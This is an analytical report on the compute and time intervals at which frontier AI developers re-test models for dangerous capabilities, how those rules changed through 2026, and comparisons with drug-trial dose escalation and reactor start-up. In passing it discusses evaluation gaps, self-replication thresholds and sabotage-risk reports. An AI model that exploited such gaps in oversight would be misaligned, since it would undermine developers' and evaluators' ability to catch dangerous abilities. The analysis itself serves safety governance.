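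MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. The median trend is 16x a year, and a weighted average is 60x. The author's overall forecast for the next year is about 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

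Unlike the 3x estimate, these higher figures include post-training and measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. A commenter on the full version of the post argued that they overstate catch-up progress, because developers may tune later models to do well on benchmarks and test questions may leak into training data. The commenter added that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. The author replied that reasoning training is a real improvement in method, but accepted that extra computation per answer could make the comparison unfair.

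Agreement between the lower estimates is not strong confirmation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 3x figure alongside a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a price-based estimate of 3x. Neither the guess nor the price trend tests the assumptions behind the first figure. When post-training is included, the personal best guess of Epoch AI's author is 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x.

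A leading developer can compare its new method with its old one, so it does not need an industry average for its own tests. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon other developers could reach the same capability.

### The steps in months

The growth rates make it possible to convert steps into calendar time. If computation grows by a factor of *g* a year and efficiency by a factor of *h*, a step of factor *r* takes

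12 × ln *r* / ln(*gh*) months.

The figures in the table are calculated from an assumption that computation grows 5x a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1x a year for notable models and say that the trend for the best model at each date is steeper.

| Efficiency growth per year | 2x step | 4x step | 6x step | Rise in effective compute in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months | 2.0x |
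| 6x | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 2.3x |
| 16x | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.0x |
| 60x | 1.5 months | 2.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.2x |

Raising the efficiency estimate from 3x to 60x only about halves the time effective compute takes to rise fourfold, because the formula uses logarithms. On all but the highest estimate, a developer that tests every three months will run its next test before effective compute has risen that much.

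The 2025 capability scale provides a partial check. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so if a 4x step is worth 0.23 units, they took about five months to gain that much, which is close to the figure in the second row. This calculation doesn't assume a rate of growth in computation, but it uses the same Llama estimate as the 6x figure. Using the separate values for the three model families gives a range of 3.6 to 6 months.

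These are averages, and developers increase compute in bursts. In a 100-day training run at constant speed, the total compute used rises 4x between about day 6 and day 25, and 4x again between day 25 and day 100. Anthropic warned that performance may not rise in proportion to compute during a run, and that a partly trained model has not yet had all its fine-tuning. An evaluator who tests the model on day 25 may underestimate what the training method can do with that amount of compute.

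### Gains after pre-training

Developers can also make a finished model much more capable at little cost. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of doing this, called post-training enhancements, and expresses the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well after the enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

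In one case, a second model checks proposed solutions to mathematical problems. When researchers gave this model feedback on each step of the reasoning, the score rose by 8 percentage points. With the older kind of feedback, a model with about 200 times the pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the improvement was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

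| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9x on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Teaching it to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a checking model | over 26x on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200x |
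| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5x on some science and mathematics tests, over 67x on harder ones | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave a gain of more than 5x. A single one could therefore use up most or all of a 6x buffer on the relevant tasks, without any new pre-training. Anthropic allowed for this by counting a model as dangerous if enhancements costing less than 1% as much as its training could bring it to the dangerous level. That limit covers most of the surveyed enhancements, but not the fine-tuning on scientific text.

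The gains from enhancements are much less general than those from larger training runs. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A high figure can also mean that extra pre-training does little for the task, so even a modest improvement looks like an enormous rise in compute. Davidson and colleagues took their data from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their methods. They expect the combined gain from several enhancements to be well below the product of the separate gains. They conclude that evaluators should test models with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model may later do.

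Later evidence also points to large gains. Epoch AI lists a 2025 estimate that early reasoning models gained about 10x in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics benchmarks. It also lists an informal, unexplained figure from Anthropic of 3x a year for post-training. On the 2025 capability scale, the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The method used to find this acceleration falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so the date and size of the change are uncertain.

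Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This can greatly improve the model's performance in mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer that tracked effective compute only through test loss could miss the gain. It could use benchmark scores instead, but benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the maximum.

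### More computation per answer

A model can also do better on a task without further training if it uses more computation when it runs. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment with AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and selects a few to submit. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger version had used about 100 times as much training compute.

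Effective compute is a property of the trained model, so it stays the same whether the user asks for a thousand attempts or a million. Similarly, Mach number did not reflect the rising load in the simulated F/A-18 descent. An evaluator therefore needs to state how much computation the model could use per answer, because a user who allows more computation may find abilities that did not appear in the test.

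### What developers disclose

An inspector at a nuclear plant can compare the operator's power readings with the next hold point, but outsiders usually cannot make a similar comparison for an AI model. Epoch AI says that its researchers often don't know a model's training compute, and that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable growth trend. The MIRI analysis of recent models also used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

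To check whether a model released in 2026 had 2x, 4x or 6x the effective compute of the last model evaluated, an outsider would need the amount of computation, the developer's reference method and the developer's test results for both models. If the developer published only the amount of computation, outsiders would have to rely on its statement that the next test is not yet due.

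## The 2x, 4x and 6x intervals and what became of them

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three leading AI developers published rules for how much effective compute could increase before they again tested a model for dangerous abilities. All three have since dropped the numbers they chose.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute that calls for a test | 4x | more than 2x | 6x |
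| Other occasion for a test | every three months | a major algorithmic breakthrough | every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Buffer | 6x | no figure | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |

Anthropic's promise was firmer than Google's. Anthropic wrote that it would conduct the tests, while Google wrote that it was aiming to do so, called its framework exploratory, and planned to have the framework working by early 2025.

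### The stated reasons

Anthropic tested at regular intervals "in order to limit the amount of overshoot that is possible", and made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue during the tests. A 2x interval with a 3x buffer would serve both purposes equally well and leave the same margin for continued training, so these purposes don't explain why Anthropic chose a 4x interval and a 6x buffer.

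The company also thought that more dangerous capability levels might call for tests every 2x, or for a more conservative buffer to allow for improvements made after pre-training. It gave no method for working out how much smaller the steps should become as the danger grew.

OpenAI (2023) wanted its tests to catch "any non-trivial capability change". To derive a 2x interval from that standard, the company would have needed to know how much a dangerous ability typically changes when effective compute doubles. It cited no such measurement, and it described its own danger levels as speculative. It also called for tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough, and these can catch gains that may not show up in test loss.

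Google gave "the gap between rounds of evaluation" as the reason for its buffer. The size of the buffer follows from the size of the interval, but the framework doesn't explain why the interval should be 6x.

### What it takes to set an alarm 6x early

A developer can place an alarm 6x below a dangerous level only if it knows how test scores rise with effective compute. Anthropic defined one of its dangerous levels as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that a model would need to copy itself and survive without human help. If the odds of success rise in proportion to effective compute, a model with a sixth of the effective compute of one at that level has odds of one to six, so the alarm should go off at a 14% success rate. The right setting is very different if the odds rise more slowly or more quickly.

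| Odds of success rise with | Success rate at 6x below the 50% level |
|---|---|
| the square root of effective compute | 29% |
| effective compute | 14% |
| the square of effective compute | 2.7% |
| the cube of effective compute | 0.5% |

If the developer assumes simple proportion and sets the alarm at 14%, but the odds rise with the square, the alarm is only about 2.4x below the dangerous level. A 4x step can then take the model from just under the alarm to 1.6x past that level, even though the policy's stated buffer is 6x.

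Lowering the alarm to 2.7% would restore the buffer but make the test results harder to interpret. In 100 attempts, the evaluators would expect about three successes, with roughly a one in four chance of seeing one or none. They would need many more attempts, or easier tasks that give an earlier sign of the same ability.

Investigators in drug trials face the same problem with the steepness of the toxicity curve. Anthropic did not claim to know how steeply risk rises as its models grow. In the policy that set the 6x buffer, it wrote that it was unclear how much models would have to grow to present a significant risk of catastrophe. The 6x figure was a target for the people designing the tests and did not come from a measurement.

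### How long training can continue during a test

Anthropic's 4x interval inside a 6x buffer left a factor of 1.5 for training to continue while the evaluators worked.

If a developer trains at constant speed with unchanged methods, the compute used is proportional to the time elapsed. A 1.5x increase therefore gives the evaluators half as long as the run had lasted when it was tested. A run tested on day 60 reaches 1.5x on day 90, which gives them 30 days. A run tested on day 20 reaches it on day 30, which gives them 10.

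| Interval | Buffer | Room for further growth | Time for a test that starts on day 20 | Time for a test that starts on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6x | 3x | 40 days | 120 days |
| 4x | 6x | 1.5x | 10 days | 30 days |
| 6x | 6x | none | none | none |

Anthropic warned that serious evaluations could take a long time because evaluators would probably have to fine-tune the model first. To save effort, it proposed starting with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to harder ones only if the model did well.

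The last row shows Google's arrangement. Google could have paused training during each test, which would have removed the need for any room, or created some room by setting the alarm lower than its framework required. It did plan to pause development, or add measures such as a more precise test, if a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready. Either step would help only if the test result came in time.

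Gains within Google's two intervals could also combine. A model might gain 5.9x in effective compute and nearly three months of better fine-tuning before either test was due. If the fine-tuning were equivalent to another 1.3x and the compute figure left it out, the total rise would be 7.7x. Google promised an alarm before a model came within 6x of the dangerous level or within three months of fine-tuning, but its framework did not cover a model approaching in both ways at once.

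### OpenAI's danger levels

OpenAI had no numerical buffer, but its risk ratings could work like one. It planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. OpenAI said it would release to customers only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those rated high or lower after safeguards. The company could therefore treat a "high" rating as a warning that "critical" might be next.

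Whether the warning came early enough would depend on how far apart the two levels were. In cybersecurity, a model rated high could, without human help, find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them. A model rated critical could do the same for flaws of every severity in all software. The framework did not estimate how large an increase in effective compute would take a model from high to critical. If the increase was less than 2x, a model could go from medium to critical between two tests.

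OpenAI meant to cover this gap with forecasts. Its duties applied when a model reached a level or when the company predicted that it would, and a dedicated team was to study how dangerous abilities grew with scale and report to the leadership every month. A good forecast can serve as a buffer. Flight-test engineers rely on one when they extend a damping curve they already have to the next planned speed. OpenAI had no such curve yet and was promising research that might produce one.

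### What a developer does after an overshoot

Anthropic had a plan in case it discovered that a model had already passed a dangerous level during training. Staff would immediately lock down access to the model's weights (the learned parameters needed to run it), and the chief executive and the head of security would meet to consider whether to delete the weights. The company would then investigate and change the policy, for example by testing more often. An overshoot would thus have counted as evidence about the step size, much as unexpected toxicity in a drug trial changes the next dose.

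The plan also covered a model that was already on sale when Anthropic realised that its tests had underestimated it. The company would stop supplying the model to new customers and review existing uses, but expected that, thanks to the buffer, it would seldom have to withdraw it. The 6x buffer therefore also had to cover abilities that the testers had missed, but in the worst case the step and the training during the test would already have used it up.

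### Anthropic's first year of testing

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its compliance with the policy and reported several lapses, including finishing its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. The overshoot was small, since at the growth rates discussed earlier, effective compute would have risen by 2% or 3% in three days. Anthropic said the delay had let its teams improve their methods for drawing out what the model could do, making the tests better than they would have been on time.

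A more serious lapse was that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. But in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, such techniques improved results on some benchmarks by more than the 6x buffer allowed for. If those gains carried over to tests of dangerous abilities, which they may not, an evaluation without the techniques could miss a dangerous model however short the interval between evaluations.

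The company also admitted that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the danger was minimal for the time being, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need quantitative predictions later.

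This is the best available evidence on whether the original numbers worked, and it comes from the developer with the most detailed policy. The interval was easy to follow to within three days. The buffer was harder to verify. The company could not show that its alarm was set where the policy required, so nobody could check whether a 4x step was small enough.

### Fewer tests and no fixed buffer

Anthropic put the second version of the policy into effect in the same month. It kept the 4x interval but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. In the changelog of its later policy, Anthropic wrote that a three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

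The company dropped the fixed 6x buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer size confidently. Testers instead had to informally forecast how a model's results would change before the next full round of evaluation, and argue that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level without surprising advances.

As of version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a full assessment, and if so, fully assessed it. A model qualified if it had gained 4x in effective compute on automated tests in relevant fields, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Because the comparison was with the last model fully assessed, two successive models that each gained 2x would together reach 4x and trigger a full assessment.

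Anthropic had also made its definition of effective compute more specific. It planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science, which reduces the risk that a large improvement in a dangerous subject disappears in an average over all kinds of text. The measure covered only the pretrained model. Anthropic had no metric for later improvements, so it counted them in calendar time.

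At Anthropic's informal figure of 3x a year, post-training gains come to roughly 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. If a model had gained almost 4x from pre-training when the time limit arrived, its total gain would be about 5.3x under a three-month rule and 6.9x under a six-month rule. Only the first is within the old 6x buffer. The 3x figure is too uncertain to show that six months was a mistake, but it suggests that the change from three months to six used up more than the margin previously left for training during the tests.

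Under version 2.2, testers should ideally finish the full assessment and reach a decision within about a month of the 4x mark. At constant speed, a model that reaches the mark on day 60 grows by 1.5x in the following month, which matches the margin in the original policy, but a model that reaches it on day 30 doubles in that time.

### Shorter steps near the threshold

Version 2.2 also contains the closest parallel in these policies to the shrinking steps of a reactor start-up. If an assessment found a model just below a dangerous level, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic also promised that if a model needed the stronger security measures before they were in place, the company would not train any model of equal or greater capability. It would pause any training run whose effective compute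 reached 1x that of the model needing the stronger security.

The allowed step was therefore 4x far from the threshold and smaller near it, and no step was allowed beyond it. The officer had no formula for the smaller step. The half-distance rule that TU Dresden's students use would give one if applied to ratios, by limiting the step to the square root of the estimated factor remaining. With an estimated 4x to go, the next step could be at most 2x, which would be safe as long as the real distance was at least 2x. With an estimated 2x to go, it could be at most about 1.4x.

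Such a rule needs an estimate of the remaining distance to the threshold, and Anthropic had just said that it could not make one with confidence. To do so, it would have needed a curve of dangerous ability against effective compute, with enough measured points near the threshold to show how steep the curve was there.

### Google, OpenAI and the EU in 2025

Google and OpenAI abandoned fixed multiples before Anthropic did. The second version of Google's framework, from February 2025, kept the early warning tests and the idea of a buffer. Google promised to test regularly instead of at 6x intervals, and said it might test more often if progress was too fast for the buffer. OpenAI's April 2025 revision tied assessments mainly to deployments, such as the planned release of each new frontier model.

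A rule that ties testing to releases puts no upper limit on the step. If a company trains a model with ten times the effective compute of its last release, the rule may not require a test until the company is preparing to release the new model. A commitment to test regularly has a similar weakness unless the developer defines "regularly".

The European Union also left the choice to developers. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makers of the most capable models should run lighter tests at suitable trigger points between full assessments. Developers may define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. The code sets no multiple, so a developer could use 2x, 4x or 6x but would have to justify the choice.

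### Anthropic drops the 4x interval

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble with the tests themselves. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A smaller compute step would have required more of these judgements without making them easier.

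Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no compute interval. The new version requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models in public use and any internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. If Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model falls within the report's scope.

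| Anthropic's policy | When a check is due | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | 4x in effective compute, or three months | 6x |
| Versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4x in effective compute, or six months | no fixed figure, but informal forecasts |
| Versions 3.0 to 3.4, from February 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model | no fixed figure |

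"Notably more capable" used to mean 4x or six months. "Significantly more capable" has no number, so the company decides case by case. That may be an improvement if 4x was a poor guide to danger, since staff can now respond to a worrying result at 1.5x. But outsiders no longer have a fixed rule for judging whether a report is late.

The policy no longer limits how much a model may grow between evaluations, but this does not prove that Anthropic tests less often than before. The policy still commits the company to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to describe the results.

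### What a calendar interval allows

If a step is set as a fixed number of months, it gets larger when progress speeds up. In version 3.4 of its policy, effective from July 2026, Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of AI progress by supposing that compute and efficiency each normally grow 3x a year, or 9x together. Two years of such progress in one year would be 81x. The table converts these rates into the rise between reports.

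| Time between checks | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7x | 3x |
| 6 months | 3x | 9x |
| 7 months | 3.6x | 13x |

In this example, the step between reports six months apart is smaller than the old 4x at the normal rate, but at the doubled rate it is 9x, which is larger than the old buffer. The last row is included because version 3.4 lets a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be seven months old just before the next report appears.

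A doubled rate of this kind is one of the two conditions under which Anthropic would say that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, provided that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. The calendar interval would therefore allow the largest steps in the situation that the policy treats as most dangerous. A 4x rule would have adjusted automatically, making a test due about every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. The additional analyses for significantly more capable models should fill some of the gap, but only once the company recognises that a model qualifies.

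The company has also become less sure that capabilities grow smoothly. In 2024 it cited smooth improvement as a reason it didn't need a precise buffer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, evidence from the last model is less useful for predicting the next, whether the developer measures the step in months or in compute.

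### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

The interval in the first policy mattered because an alarm could require Anthropic to pause training. The company promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, whatever other companies did, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. It allowed the rules to be loosened only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

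Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0, arguing that the total risk depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

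This argument about pausing doesn't count against measuring, because a company could test after every 4x and publish the result without promising to stop. Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping prescribed tests, saying it could not specify in detail beforehand which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. That supports leaving the content of the tests open, but it is less directly relevant to how often to run them.

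Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits itself to delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
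- All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

In the first situation, the hold can end because a rival has caught up, even if the safety argument is still missing. A reactor operator waiting for test results at 50% power could not go to 75% just because another plant had. The difference follows from Anthropic's belief that waiting might become pointless if another AI developer goes ahead without checks, whereas a reactor operator still has reason to wait when another plant does so.

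Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated more clearly that it is free to pause in any other circumstances. In version 3.4, it says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer. However, a preset trigger no longer requires it to pause.

### The dispute over the change

Critics have treated the loss of the unconditional pause as more important than the loss of the interval. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, goes through a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who had criticised a draft AI bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. One complaint is that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Others are that Anthropic spends heavily on using AI to speed up its own research and has signed deals for $500 billion of computing. Together, the complaints describe a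 company that is scaling up faster while loosening the rule meant to stop it.

Dario Amodei answered with a list of his own, which included supporting export controls, filtering out biological content very aggressively and delaying the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. The Mythos delay shows that the company can hold a model back without a compute interval requiring it, but not that it would do so again under stronger commercial pressure, which is what a binding rule is meant to ensure.

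In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, including whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The words "or required" matter because the essay goes on to propose principles for legislation. A legal duty on every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise.

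In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is not persuaded that good practice by one company is enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he regards even Anthropic's standards as badly inadequate for much more capable systems, and objects that the company encourages others to race towards them while showing how to behave responsibly. He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether careful operation can keep the risk acceptably low. If it can, a flexible policy run by competent people may work better than a fixed multiple that nobody could derive, but otherwise the fixed multiple at least provided a reason to stop.

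### Holds on training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training in 2026, apparently because of incidents rather than a scheduled test after a rise in effective compute. Such holds come after something has gone wrong, whereas the original intervals were meant to give a warning while the model was still below the dangerous level.

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, Anthropic said in November that it had put part of its current policy into operation, shortly before its planned stock market flotation. A second-hand summary is weak evidence for the details. If the report is right, a completed 4x step is unlikely to have been the cause, because the policy had contained no such step since February.

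## What smaller steps cost

Raising an escalation variable tenfold takes four doublings, seven steps of 40% or nine of 33%. A team that switches from doubling to 33% steps therefore has to stop, test and decide more than twice as often. With 10% steps it would stop 25 times, while an AI developer using 4x steps would stop only twice.

A hold makes a cancer trial longer and means more patients get too little of the drug. It leaves a power company with less electricity to sell, adds flights to a flight-test program, and takes up an AI developer's money and testers' time. The best estimates of the drawbacks and benefits of smaller steps come from cancer trials.

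### Four designs tested on the same drugs

In 1997 Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*, compared trial designs on simulated patients. They first fitted a model to the data from each of 20 real trials, which had tested nine drugs between them. In the model, a patient who takes dose *d*, after a total dose *D* in earlier courses, has a toxicity score of

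*y* = log(*d* + *aD*) + *b* + *e*.

Here *a* measures how much toxicity builds up over repeated courses, *b* how sensitive the patient is, and *e* how much the same patient varies between courses. Higher scores mean worse toxicity, and three cut-off points divide the scores into grades. For each real trial, the researchers then simulated 1,000 trials under each of four designs:

- Design 1 follows the 3+3 rule with 40% steps.
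- Design 2 also uses 40% steps but treats one patient per dose until one has a dose-limiting toxicity, or two have moderate toxicity, in their first course. It then switches to design 1.
- Design 3 is the same as design 2, except that it roughly doubles the dose at each step of the one-patient phase.
- Design 4 is like design 3, but toxicity in any course, not just the first, can end the fast phase.

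In designs 2 to 4, patients who have had at most mild toxicity also get a higher dose in their next course. The table gives averages per trial, assuming that every patient stays for three courses.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients in the trial | 39.9 | 24.4 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| Patients with mild toxicity at worst | 23.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
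| Patients with grade 3 toxicity at worst | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Patients with grade 4 toxicity at worst | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Share of patients with grade 3 or 4 | 18% | 38% | 53% | 45% |

The researchers count patients as undertreated if they have no more than mild toxicity. Most of the reduction in undertreatment comes from treating fewer patients at each low dose. Design 2 uses the same 40% steps as design 1 but undertreats 15 fewer patients.

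Designs 2 and 3 differ only in step size. Doubling the dose leaves four fewer patients undertreated, but about two more have a severe toxicity (grade 3 or 4). The smaller steps therefore leave about two more patients undertreated for each severe toxicity they prevent.

Some of the extra harm comes from raising the dose within the same patient. Without it, design 2 causes 7.4 severe toxicities per trial, the same as design 1, and design 3 causes 8.9. Design 2 also undertreats 10.3 patients instead of 23.3.

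Design 4 also doubles the dose, but it causes almost the same number of severe toxicities as design 2 (9.4 against 9.2) and undertreats three fewer patients. Paying attention to later courses made up for nearly all the protection lost to larger steps. These figures are averages, and in three of the 20 trials, all with very steep toxicity curves, designs 2 and 4 caused grade 4 toxicity in over three more patients than design 1 did.

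Simon and colleagues measured trial length in cohorts, the groups of patients treated at each dose. Design 2 needed slightly more cohorts than design 1, because it sometimes raised the dose too far and had to lower it again. Designs 3 and 4 needed substantially fewer. The number of cohorts largely determines how long a trial lasts if patients are easy to recruit, because enrolling three then takes little longer than enrolling one. If patients are scarce, the number of patients matters more.

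All four designs were about equally accurate at finding the maximum tolerated dose. The researchers argued against steps much smaller than 40% because patients vary so much that investigators usually can't predict the dose needed for a desired effect more precisely than to within 40%. Much smaller steps would add holds without locating that dose any better.

### Faster designs in real trials

Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006), in *Accelerated titration designs*, reviewed 36 published trials of these designs, with 911 patients in total. Four trials exceeded the eventual recommended dose during the initial fast phase. One of the 13 deaths from toxicity across all the trials occurred in that phase. The reviewers caution that a fast start may also have led some trials to overshoot by more later.

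This record applies mainly to drugs for which investigators already expected large steps to be safe. Investigators tended to choose the faster designs for drugs from familiar chemical classes or for biological drugs with little risk of severe, irreversible organ damage.

According to Dancey and colleagues, investigators usually observe patients at each dose for one course, or for four to eight weeks if patients take the drug continuously. At four to eight weeks per hold, using 33% steps instead of doubling would add 20 to 40 weeks to a tenfold escalation. Side effects of newer targeted drugs, which act on specific molecules in cancer cells, may appear later in treatment. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* therefore includes longer observation among its suggested changes to the 3+3 design, which would make every extra hold longer.

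Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, compared 84 trials of targeted drugs that had reached a maximum tolerated dose. The table covers the three main designs.

| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Continual reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Mean ratio of tolerated dose to starting dose | 9 | 22 | 30 |
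| Median number of dose levels | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Mean number of patients above the tolerated dose | 9 | 10 | 4 |

The mean number of patients treated below the tolerated dose was similar for all three designs, at 19 to 23, even though the newer designs covered a much wider range of doses. This may not mean the newer designs are better, because investigators chose a design for each drug instead of assigning designs at random. Le Tourneau and colleagues think investigators probably chose faster designs when animal tests had shown a wide gap between effective and toxic doses. If so, the wider range reflects the drugs more than the designs.

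Dancey and colleagues also noticed that investigators using accelerated designs often start at a much lower dose than they would with the standard design. This raises the ratio and cancels some of the time saved. The 2012 review can't show how much time was saved overall, since only 20 of the 84 trial reports gave the trial's length.

A statistical model can also reduce the drawbacks of closely spaced doses. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* explains that designs that use such a model, unlike the 3+3 design, can handle many candidate doses with little loss of performance.

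### Reactors and aircraft

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants operators to complete power ascension in an "orderly and expeditious manner". Under its guide, operators should schedule enough time for comprehensive tests to keep the ascension orderly. Earlier operators typically allowed at least three months for start-up testing, and an operator who plans much less should justify it.

The guide gives another reason for moving quickly, besides making faults easier to repair: slow progress may be a sign that the operator can't run or maintain the plant properly or that the design has a basic problem. Adding many more holds to the schedule would make this sign harder to recognise.

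Holds also reduce the plant's output. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts at full power loses about 12,000 megawatt-hours for each day it stays at 50%. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that is $600,000 a day. The daily cost would be $900,000 at 25% power and $300,000 at 75%.

For aircraft, the time that smaller steps add depends on how quickly engineers can analyse the data. The FAA's limit of two new speeds per flight applies to teams without live data. Such a team would need at least five flights to add 100 knots in 10-knot steps, and at least ten in 5-knot steps. With live data, an extra test point may take only minutes. Every extra flight that smaller steps require also exposes the crew to some risk.

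### Time and money for AI evaluations

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations by outside testers, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Testers often get less time. The following examples come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), which draws on evaluators' reports and developers' system cards (documents describing a model and its tests). An AI model researched the list, and the list's publisher spot-checked the results.

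| Model | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list doesn't cover the developers' own tests. Apollo Research, another evaluator, decided not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

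Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much during a longer evaluation that the results no longer apply to the released version.

If training continues during testing, the time a thorough test takes limits how small the steps can be. If computation grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute rises by a factor of about 1.23 in four weeks, so a team running four-week assessments back to back could not use smaller steps than that. With 2x steps, each assessment would take up about 30% of the time between checks.

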